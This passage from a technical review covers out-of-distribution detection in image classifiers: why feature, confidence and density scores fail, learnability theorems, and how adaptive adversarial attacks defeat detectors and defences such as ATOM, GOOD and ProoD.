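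They argue that feature scores measure only whether an input's features are unusual, and logit scores only whether its label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and ordinary training does not ensure that such inputs have unusual features or uncertain labels. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever features distinguish them, and an aeroplane may happen to have the features of a typical dog.

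### New classes with familiar features

In their simplest test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it correctly classified 95% of test images from them. They then showed it dogs, a semantic shift. Cats were the only animals in the training set, so the network could recognise them by features that dogs share, and its features for cats and dogs overlapped almost entirely. Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with high confidence, nearly identical to its confidence on real trucks.

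A network with 1,000 classes has to learn more varied features, so these small examples might exaggerate the problem. Li and colleagues therefore also tested two ResNets and two vision transformers (ViTs), all trained on ImageNet. The OOD images came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains images from ImageNet categories that do not overlap in meaning with the 1,000 training classes.

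Li and colleagues estimated how much of a detector's error comes from the features themselves by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. A real detector has no OOD images to learn from. On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. A classifier with a curved boundary might separate features that a linear one cannot, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible.

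Much of the rest of the error came from directions in feature space that are unrelated to novelty. Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a new class shifts one of them by 5. That feature alone would detect the class almost perfectly. But the squared Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from all 100 features, so the shift raises its average from 100 to 125. Random variation in the other features moves the total by about 14 either way, which reduces the AUROC to about 0.87.

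Li and colleagues measured this loss by running principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, on the familiar and OOD features together. They kept the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average, and for the two ViTs it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

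The useful directions depended on the kind of novelty. For one of the ViTs, the 32 directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Lee and Kang likewise found that detectors fitted on some OOD datasets lose accuracy on others. Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data, but it gave the ViTs little or no improvement on ImageNet-OOD.

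### Confidence on ambiguous and new images

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and have more than one correct label, which lowers softmax confidence even though the images are familiar. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, logit scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. The networks made the opposite error on the "striped" images in Textures, where they were as confident as on familiar images.

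At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, softmax confidence accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images across 14 models and the three OOD datasets. The other logit scores, including energy, also accepted over 60% on average. Adding softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance helped on Textures but did not clearly help on the other two datasets. The network computes its logits from its features, so when the features of a new class overlap with those of a known one, the logits cannot separate the two classes either.

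Detection improved slowly with model size. On ImageNet-OOD, softmax confidence accepted 83% of the new images with a ResNet-18 and 56% with ViT-G/14, a very large model pretrained on web-scale data. Even for ViT-G/14, the oracle's error was over 5%, and the best practical detector did much worse.

### Why a better density model may detect worse

If a classifier learns the wrong thing, one could instead model the density of the familiar inputs, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and reject inputs where it is low. But Bayes' rule shows that this is only part of what detection needs. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs is new and their density is $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, then

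$$q(x) = \frac{\pi \, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi \, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi) \, p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

So $q(x)$ depends on the ratio of the two densities, and familiar data provide only one of them.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs come from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and new ones from $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. The points $2$ and $-2$ have the same familiar density, 0.054, so a density threshold must treat them alike. But the ratio of new to familiar density is

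$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = e^{2x-2},$$

which is 7.4 at $2$ and 0.0025 at $-2$. If one input in ten is new, $q(x)$ is 0.45 at the first point and about 0.0003 at the second.

A perfect model of the familiar data has an AUROC of 0.855 here, while ranking inputs by the ratio gives 0.921. Moving the model's mean from 0 to $-1$ makes it fit the familiar data less well but raises its AUROC to 0.919. The further the mean moves in that direction, the better the model detects these new inputs.

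A developer may still have good reason to use the accurate model. If the new inputs came from $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, the model with its mean at $-1$ would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, while the accurate model would still have an AUROC of 0.855. The developer cannot learn from familiar data which side new inputs will appear on, and the accurate model works equally well on both. Density is therefore a reasonable hedge when the developer knows nothing about the new inputs, even though it does not estimate $q(x)$.

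The same conflict appears in real networks. Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model with one Gaussian distribution per class. Li and colleagues fitted this model to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. As they did so, the model fitted the familiar data steadily worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better.

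### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Nguyen and colleagues had suggested that a model of $p(x)$ might identify their fooling images as improbable. Generative models seemed suited to this because they learn a distribution of images and can usually assign a likelihood to any image. But Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds on CIFAR-10 and found that all of them gave photographs of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own animals and vehicles. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) confirmed the result for one of these kinds and reports the same reversal for a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits.

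The unfamiliar images with high likelihoods tend to be simple. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Joan Serrà and colleagues found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood.

The highest density can fall where there are no training images. As a simplified model, suppose each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image is drawn independently from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, with 0 as mid-grey. The density is proportional to $e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2/2}$, so a uniformly mid-grey image has the highest density. A typical image has a squared length of about 3,072, so its density is lower by a factor of $e^{1536}$. Yet uniformly mid-grey images practically never occur, because almost every draw has a length near $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$.

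One proposed remedy is to test whether an input is typical instead of whether its density is high. In this model, a test based on length would reject the grey image, whose length is 0, but would accept an image in which every value is 1, because it has exactly the typical length. A test based on the average value would reject that second image, since the average of 3,072 draws is nearly always within 0.06 of zero, but it would accept the grey image, whose average is 0. Li and colleagues object that someone has to choose which property to test, and the right choice depends on the new inputs.

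Even an accurate likelihood may reflect distinctions that do not matter. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the pictures show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures these frequencies would assign an ordinary dog a much lower likelihood than a cat, although both are familiar.

Serrà and colleagues corrected the likelihood for the image's complexity and reported that this detected new inputs at least as well as the best methods of the time. Their score corresponds to a likelihood ratio, so the correction in effect assumes a $p_{\text{out}}$ under which simple images are common. This assumption about new inputs fits house numbers and digits, but it cannot be confirmed from the familiar images.

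Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, and scored each image by how poorly the model denoised it. The model, trained on ImageNet, recognised iNaturalist images as unfamiliar reasonably well but failed badly on images from Textures. It could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them.

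### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to measure epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which function is right given limited data. A developer can train several networks on the same data and see whether they disagree. If $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $\bar{p}$ the average prediction of all $M$ networks, and $H$ the entropy, then

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I,$$

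where the first term on the right is the networks' average uncertainty and $I$ is their disagreement, the epistemic part. Suppose one network gives an aeroplane a 0.9 probability of being a cat and another gives it a 0.9 probability of being a dog. The average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, each network's own entropy is 0.33, and the disagreement is 0.37. On a blurred photograph for which both networks split their probability evenly, the disagreement is zero. The measure thus separates the two cases that softmax confidence confuses.

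Li and colleagues object that this disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With enough photographs of cats and dogs, every network may learn the same function and give the aeroplane the same label, even though the aeroplane is still a new kind of input. They tested this with a linear classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, built on fixed features, and approximated the range of weights compatible with its training data. As they added data, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single classifier.

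This objection works well for a linear classifier on fixed features, because enough data will determine its weights. Data constrains deep networks less. D'Amour and colleagues found that networks with equal accuracy on familiar data could behave differently on shifted data, so some disagreement about aeroplanes might remain however many cats and dogs the networks train on. But that disagreement would depend on what the networks happened to learn differently. If they all relied on the same feature of dogs, they could all classify the aeroplane as a dog.

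### A class for everything else

Adding a "none of these" class gives the network a correct answer for the aeroplane. Li and colleagues consider this the most natural fix, but the new class needs training examples. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these", and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. It recognised bottles and cans as new because they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

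An extra class is therefore useful when developers know roughly what the new inputs will be. On a food-sorting line, for instance, they could photograph the packaging and gloves that sometimes fall onto the belt. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that detectors trained on labelled OOD data tend to outperform others but need complete and relevant examples. In Li and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure with photographs improved detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits.

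### When detection is learnable

These experiments do not show whether a better algorithm could succeed with familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues defined success and proved that it is often impossible. They extended the results to AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024).

Let $R_{\text{in}}(h)$ be the average loss of classifier $h$ on familiar inputs, counting both wrong labels and wrongful rejections, and $R_{\text{out}}(h)$ its loss on new inputs that it fails to reject. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is new, the total risk is

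$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h).$$

Now take a collection of possible situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with a new one. Detection is learnable for this collection if a single algorithm $A$, given a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R^{\alpha}(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

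for every pair in the collection and every $\alpha$. In other words, with enough familiar data the algorithm must come close to the best classifier in the family $\mathcal{H}$, whatever the new inputs turn out to be.

The first obstacle is overlap, which occurs when the same input could be either familiar or new. Suppose certain blurred images are equally common among familiar and new inputs. A system should accept these images if 1% of all inputs are new, but reject them if 90% are. The training set is the same in both cases, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both. Fang and colleagues prove that overlap makes detection unlearnable whenever the classifiers an algorithm can choose from include some with zero risk on familiar inputs and some with zero risk on new ones. The second condition is easy to meet, because a classifier that rejects everything has zero risk on new inputs.

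Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and new inputs do not overlap and the classifier family has finite VC dimension. Such families include standard neural networks, and finite VC dimension normally guarantees learning in ordinary classification. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that detection is still impossible in general when the algorithm can use any classifier and draw as many familiar examples as it needs, with no limit fixed in advance.

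In one of Garov and Chaudhuri's examples, each classifier accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one, and new inputs always take that excluded value. The algorithm is trained on a finite list of familiar numbers, so the excluded number could be any number not on the list. If the algorithm accepts unseen numbers, it may accept the excluded one, and if it rejects them all, it may reject almost every familiar input. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every situation where familiar and new inputs do not overlap. Here $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are new, and the risk counts only errors in telling familiar inputs from new ones. If a tenth of inputs are new, the bound is 9%, only slightly below the 10% risk of accepting everything.

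Detection becomes learnable again under stronger assumptions about how familiar and new inputs are arranged. The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's main results for inputs with two or more dimensions. In every row, no input can be both familiar and new.

| Further assumption | Learnable if the algorithm decides when to stop sampling | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
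| New inputs lie more than a known distance $\tau$ from familiar ones | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
| The density of either group has no sudden jumps, to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum size |
| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region | No | No |
| Familiar inputs occupy a convex region and have a density | Yes | No |

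If the gap $\tau$ between familiar and new inputs is known, the algorithm can accept anything within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts a new input, and as examples accumulate, the accepted region grows to cover the familiar region. The nearest-neighbour score works in much the same way, and Fang and colleagues note that it succeeds in this case if the input space is bounded. Smooth densities help for a related reason. A density that cannot jump must fall towards zero before it reaches the other group, so few inputs lie near the border.

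Fang and colleagues also give conditions under which detection is learnable. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, for example, detection is learnable exactly when each of them has a classifier that is nearly optimal both on the familiar inputs and on every new distribution that might accompany them. For sufficiently large neural networks, if familiar and new inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images of CIFAR-10's size, so the result guarantees very little for a training set of 50,000.

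A gap between familiar and new inputs is more useful in practice, but covering the familiar region can take very many examples. Salvatore and colleagues estimated that photographs of one class vary in up to roughly 20 independent directions. In a region with 20 directions, halving $\tau$ multiplies the number of examples needed by about a million.

The gap between familiar and new inputs must also exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of dogs and cats differ, but the aeroplane-cat-truck network mapped them to features that overlapped almost completely. This created the kind of overlap that makes detection unlearnable.

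### How far the critique reaches

The theorems concern the worst case in a collection, but a developer usually faces one application. Garov and Chaudhuri observe that detection works reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data and benchmarks may have the favourable properties their positive results assume. Pasarkar and Dieng's results are consistent with this, since their detector did far better on iNaturalist than on SSB-hard, where familiar and new images are less likely to be clearly separated.

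A detector with good average results can still fail in ways its developer would not expect. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that leading feature-based detectors do well on complex new images but worse on sensor noise and on simple images such as digits and textures. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks and found that detection could depend on the colour of an artefact in the image. As the colour varied, performance dropped more for feature-based methods than for confidence-based ones.

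Some apparent failures come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memos, the supposedly new class, had been in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

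Balachandran presents this work as complementary to the critique by Li and colleagues, and some of the results support it. In 19 corrected settings, a classifier with access to labelled OOD data had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such data matched it. But the gap varied. On the corrected documents, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.86 to 0.94 and the classifier 0.96 to 0.99, so "not detectable" is an exaggeration there. The phrase fits better for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, where the classifier scored 0.88 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60.

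Li and colleagues concede that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because it gives a network more varied features. Across 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy mostly detected new classes better. Some of the strongest results on ImageNet-OOD came from models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images. Those models had probably been trained on the "new" classes, so their results don't show that they can detect classes absent from their training data.

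A developer could also reply that a system need only catch its own errors, whatever distribution the input comes from. By this standard, some of the failures that Li and colleagues report may be harmless. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, a detector using logit scores also accepted at least 95% of the pairs in SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, so it did no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, which makes this a covariate shift, and accepting a pair is right whenever BART labels it correctly. Under a semantic shift, every new input the system accepts is an error, so the network that confidently classified dogs as trucks fails by this standard too.

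## Do detectors still work when someone attacks them?

Detectors miss some new classes even without an attack, and an attacker can alter a new input until the detector accepts it. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader that receives a picture of a mailbox. A working detector rejects the picture. If an attacker changes the picture slightly so that the detector accepts it, the classifier has to label the mailbox as one of the signs it knows, such as a speed limit of 70.

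### One score for two problems

An unfamiliar input and an adversarial example are both abnormal, so one detector might catch both. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the Mahalanobis score to detect both. A network can classify an altered photograph of a dog as a cat even when the photograph's features lie away from those of real cats. The detector can then catch the photograph by its distance from the mean of the cat features.

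The full detector measures the distance at several layers of the network. As in ODIN, it first changes the input slightly to make it look more familiar. It then adds up the distances, using weights that a logistic regression learns from examples of normal and abnormal inputs.

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector distinguished CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, a semantic shift, with an AUROC of 0.991. It scored 0.958 on images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack, one of the strongest of the time, compared with 0.822 for the leading earlier detector of adversarial examples. When the detector's weights were fitted only on examples of a simple one-step attack, it still scored 0.939 on Carlini-Wagner images, but its score on another attack, DeepFool, fell from 0.916 to 0.781.

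Karunanayake and colleagues argue for using one defence against both adversarial and OOD inputs. They cite economy of mechanism, a computer security principle that the smallest and simplest design is the easiest to secure. One defence also takes less computing power than two and is easier to maintain and explain. They add that adversarial and OOD inputs may share patterns, so learning to detect one could help with the other.

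The 2018 detector is not fully unified, because it needs different weights for detecting out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial ones. More importantly, Lee and colleagues tested it against attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector.

### Attackers who know about the detector

A year earlier, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had shown why that matters. They took ten detectors of adversarial examples from seven recent papers and tested them against attackers with different amounts of knowledge:

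- A zero-knowledge attacker fools the classifier without knowing that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its developers trained it, but has no access to the trained version. This attacker trains a substitute, attacks that, and hopes the results carry over.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker also knows the detector's parameters.

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even against zero-knowledge attackers, who don't know a detector is in use. With perfect knowledge of the detectors, Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

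One of the detectors was a second network, $D$, that learned to give positive values to altered digits and negative values to unaltered ones. It caught 98% of the images from a zero-knowledge attacker. To defeat it, Carlini and Wagner joined it to the classifier, whose logits are $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$, by adding one more class:

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (D(x) + 1)\,\max_j Z_j(x).$$

Suppose the classifier's top logit is 6. If $D$ is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of 9 and becomes the output, meaning the detector has flagged the image. If $D$ is $-0.5$, the extra class has a logit of 3, and the classifier's top class remains the output. An attack that makes this combined network classify an image as a seven must therefore fool both the classifier and the detector. The attack succeeded on every image, and the average Euclidean distance from the original image only rose from 2.05 without the detector to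 2.31 with it.

One detector was harder to fool. It runs the network many times, switching off random units each time, and flags an image if the answers vary. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it with a combined function like the one above, it still caught 60% of the images. They attributed this to the detector's use of softmax probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude and make gradient descent difficult. They then looked for changes that fooled many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. For digits, the changes were large enough to be nearly visible. On CIFAR-10, they were about five times larger than without the detector but still imperceptible.

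If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt, the detector would have seemed much better than it was. They recommend that researchers attack their own detectors with a function that rewards fooling both the classifier and the detector, and report false alarms as well as detections.

*TriScore* (2026) presents a detector that combines the energy score with tests of how an image responds to small changes. Its results show why the choice of function still matters. It reports attacks that give different weights to evading the detector. The table gives the share of inputs that were both misclassified and undetected, with the threshold set to flag 5% of normal inputs.

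| Network | Weight 0 (classifier only) | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 21.6% |

With Swin-T, the detector looks strong against an attacker who ignores it but is useless against one who gives it a weight of 0.5. A weight of 4 would also make it look strong, presumably because the attack then places too little weight on fooling the classifier. The same altered images also got past softmax confidence, the energy score and three other standard detectors at least 99% of the time, although nobody had optimised the images against those detectors. Adding another detector that reads the same network's outputs may therefore add little protection.

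The Mahalanobis score fails in a similar way. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it caught all of a set of heavily altered CIFAR-10 images when the attacker ignored the detector, but none when the attacker took it into account. The adapted images also evaded a Mahalanobis detector fitted on different data, so an attacker needs to know only that the system measures distance in feature space. A variant with a separate covariance matrix for each class seemed to resist the attack, but its threshold came from the same data as its means and covariances, and it wrongly flagged 77% of new, unaltered images.

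### Two tasks with different attackers

Karunanayake and colleagues separate two aims that are easy to confuse. In unified robustness, an attacker alters familiar inputs to fool the classifier $f$, and new inputs arrive unaltered. If the detector $g$ returns 1 for "familiar" and 0 for "new", the requirements are

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \ \text{ for every } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is familiar} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is new.} \end{cases}$$

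They also count methods that detect altered inputs instead of classifying them correctly. In robust OOD detection, the attacker's target is the detector, which must give the right answer at every point within the budget:

$$g(x+\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is familiar} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is new} \end{cases} \qquad \text{for every } \lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon.$$

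A robust detector has to avoid two errors. With $P$ for the distribution of familiar inputs, $Q$ for that of new ones, and $\mathbb{1}$ equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, their rates are

$$E_{\text{accept}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}[g(x+\delta) = 1]\right], \qquad E_{\text{reject}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}[g(x+\delta) = 0]\right].$$

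If a detector wrongly rejects 5 of 100 ordinary cat photographs, and an attacker can make 60 of the other 95 look unfamiliar to it, then $E_{\text{reject}}$ is 65%. Chen and colleagues measure the worst case only for new inputs, so a detector can do well by their definition and still reject familiar inputs that have been changed slightly.

The aims conflict when an attacker alters an image of a cat, a familiar class. Lee and colleagues want their detector to flag the image, but robust OOD detection treats that flag as an error because the image still shows a cat. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) argue that treating altered familiar images as OOD raises unnecessary alarms. Their objection is convincing if the classifier can still recognise the cat, but if the attack has also fooled the classifier, rejecting the image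 is better than giving a wrong answer.

### How little it takes to pass as familiar

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked some of the best detectors of the time on a hard semantic shift, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the new. He changed only the new images, following the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the pixels for up to 30 small steps to make each image look more familiar to the detector. The table shows the results for 128 new images, with no pixel value changed by more than 1/255.

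| Detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

The attack lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by 57 percentage points. Before the attack, the detector did slightly better than people, whose AUROC on this task is about 0.96. Afterwards, it usually scored new images as more familiar than images that really were familiar. For example, the distance of one aeroplane picture fell from about 2,800, which is typical of new images, to about 600. A typical familiar image has a distance of about 1,000.

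Fort enlarged the images from 32 to 384 pixels a side before attacking them, so the attacker could adjust 442,368 values instead of 3,072. Changing every value by the full budget of 1/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.6, more than the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows at the original size. An attacker who could submit only the small image could change it less. Fort found that detectors were more robust at lower resolution, as one would expect, and that averaging the scores of several detectors also helped.

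Training a detector on outliers does not by itself protect it from attack. Chen and colleagues tested this method, called outlier exposure, on CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. The detector accepted 3.7% of new images before the attack and 99.9% after it.

### Training on altered outliers

Adversarial training of the classifier does not necessarily protect the detector. *HALO* (2025) shows this with a toy example whose inputs are points on a plane, with two familiar classes in the middle and outliers in two corners. The groups are far enough apart that a network could classify and detect perfectly under attack. Standard adversarial training requires stable labels around the familiar points but does not constrain the network around the outliers, so an attacker can still find points there that the network treats as familiar. The example suggests that developers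 need to train on altered versions of both the familiar data and the outliers, though a toy problem cannot show how much this matters for images.

One of the first defences of this kind came from Hein and colleagues, who proposed it alongside their theorem on ReLU networks. Their method, ACET, adds an attacker to a loss much like that of outlier exposure:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P_{\text{aux}}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \varepsilon}\,\max_k \log p(k \mid x'+\delta)\right].$$

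For each outlier $x'$, training searches within the budget for the point where the network is most confident, then adjusts the weights to lower its confidence there. If the search works well, confidence should stay low everywhere within the budget.

The search is wasted on outliers that the network already recognises easily. ATOM, the method of Chen and colleagues, therefore chooses its outliers. It gives the network an extra class for "none of these", whose probability is the OOD score, and repeats these steps in every round of training:

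1. Draw 400,000 images at random from a large auxiliary collection and compute the OOD score of each.
2. Sort them from the most familiar-looking to the least.
3. Skip the first part of the list and keep the next 100,000 images. For CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues skip the first 50,000.
4. Train on labelled familiar images and on these outliers, using PGD to alter half of each batch of outliers so that they look as familiar as possible.

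Skipping the most familiar-looking images may help because some of them could show a known class. The selection otherwise keeps outliers near the border between familiar and new images, so the network can place the border far enough from them that a small change cannot move them across it.

Chen and colleagues tested ATOM on six OOD datasets under four conditions. For the "corrupted" column, they made 75 versions of each new image with effects such as noise and blur, and used the one the detector scored as most familiar. The table gives the share of new images that each detector accepted on CIFAR-10, again with the detector set to accept 95% of familiar images.

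| Method | Unaltered | Corrupted | Attacked | Corrupted and attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 50.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ACET | 12.3% | 66.9% | 74.5% | 96.9% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.9% |

Removing the attacks from ATOM's training raised the share of attacked images it accepted by about 79 percentage points, and removing the selection of outliers raised it by about 24. ATOM's resistance to corruption is more surprising, since it had never trained on corrupted images. It did not show the same resistance on CIFAR-100, where it accepted 93.2% of corrupted images and 38.7% of attacked ones.

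### Proving that confidence stays low

A better attack than the ones Chen and colleagues tried might get more images past ATOM. In 2020 Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein proposed GOOD, a method for proving an upper limit on the network's confidence under any change to an outlier within the attack budget. It uses interval bounds, which track the range of values each unit can take.

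Suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.3, the budget is 0.1, and a unit computes $2a - 3b + 1$. Its value on the original image is 1.1. The attacker can move the first term by at most 0.2 and the second by at most 0.3, so the unit must stay between 0.6 and 1.6. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits on the differences between logits. If the "cat" logit minus the "dog" logit must lie between $-0.5$ and $0.4$, the confidence can never exceed

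$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.62.$$

GOOD trains a network to lower the provable upper limit on its confidence for outliers while still classifying familiar images. If that limit is below 0.7 for an outlier, no attack within the budget can get it past a detector that requires a confidence of 0.7.

The bounds can be much wider than the true range. If two units always compute the same value, and that value lies between 0.6 and 1.6, their difference is always zero, but subtracting one interval from the other gives a range from $-1$ to $1$. These errors build up over many layers, so a network needs narrow intervals to have useful bounds, which restricts what it can learn about the familiar classes.

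ProoD, which Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein published in 2022, avoids much of this cost by leaving the main classifier alone. A separate, smaller network estimates the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ that the input is familiar, and only this network needs interval bounds. With $K$ classes, the system's prediction is

$$p(k \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)}{K}.$$

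The classifier's own probability, $p(k \mid x, \text{in})$, cannot exceed 1. If the small network provably keeps $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ below 0.05 around an outlier and there are ten classes, the system's confidence stays below $0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145$, even if an attacker completely controls the main classifier. If the best provable limit is 0.9, the confidence could still reach 0.91, which makes the guarantee useless. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the small network distinguishes new inputs from familiar ones, and it is likely to do this worst for new classes that resemble known ones. Neither method gives any guarantee about $E_{\text{reject}}$, because an attacker may still be able to lower the confidence on a familiar image.

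### What later tests did to ATOM

According to Li, Chang and Chen, Mohammad Azizmalayeri and colleagues found in 2022 that detection became much less accurate when the attacker altered both familiar and new images. Azizmalayeri's team proposed a defence, ATD, which trains a discriminator to separate familiar images from outliers while an attacker alters both. The discriminator uses features from a network already trained adversarially, and a generator supplies artificial outliers.

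Li, Chang and Chen compared ATOM and ATD with their own defence, SaGD, which does not need outliers. SaGD trains on altered familiar images, pulling those of the same class together in feature space and pushing different classes apart. It also looks for weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, because adversarial training tends to make the loss change sharply. The detector uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image. The table gives AUROCs averaged over six OOD datasets, with an attack budget of 8/255.

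| Defence | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 0.882 | 0.726 | 0.793 | 0.785 |
| ATD | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.662 |
| SaGD | 0.958 | 0.947 | 0.873 | 0.881 |

ATOM does much worse here than in the tests by its inventors, Chen and colleagues, where it had an AUROC of 0.992 on unaltered images and 0.889 on attacked ones. The attack can't explain the lower score on unaltered images. Part of the gap is probably due to the outliers used in training. Li, Chang and Chen used photographs of food, while Chen and colleagues used a far larger and more varied collection. ATOM may depend heavily on its outliers, but this comparison can't separate that dependence from a weakness to stronger attacks.

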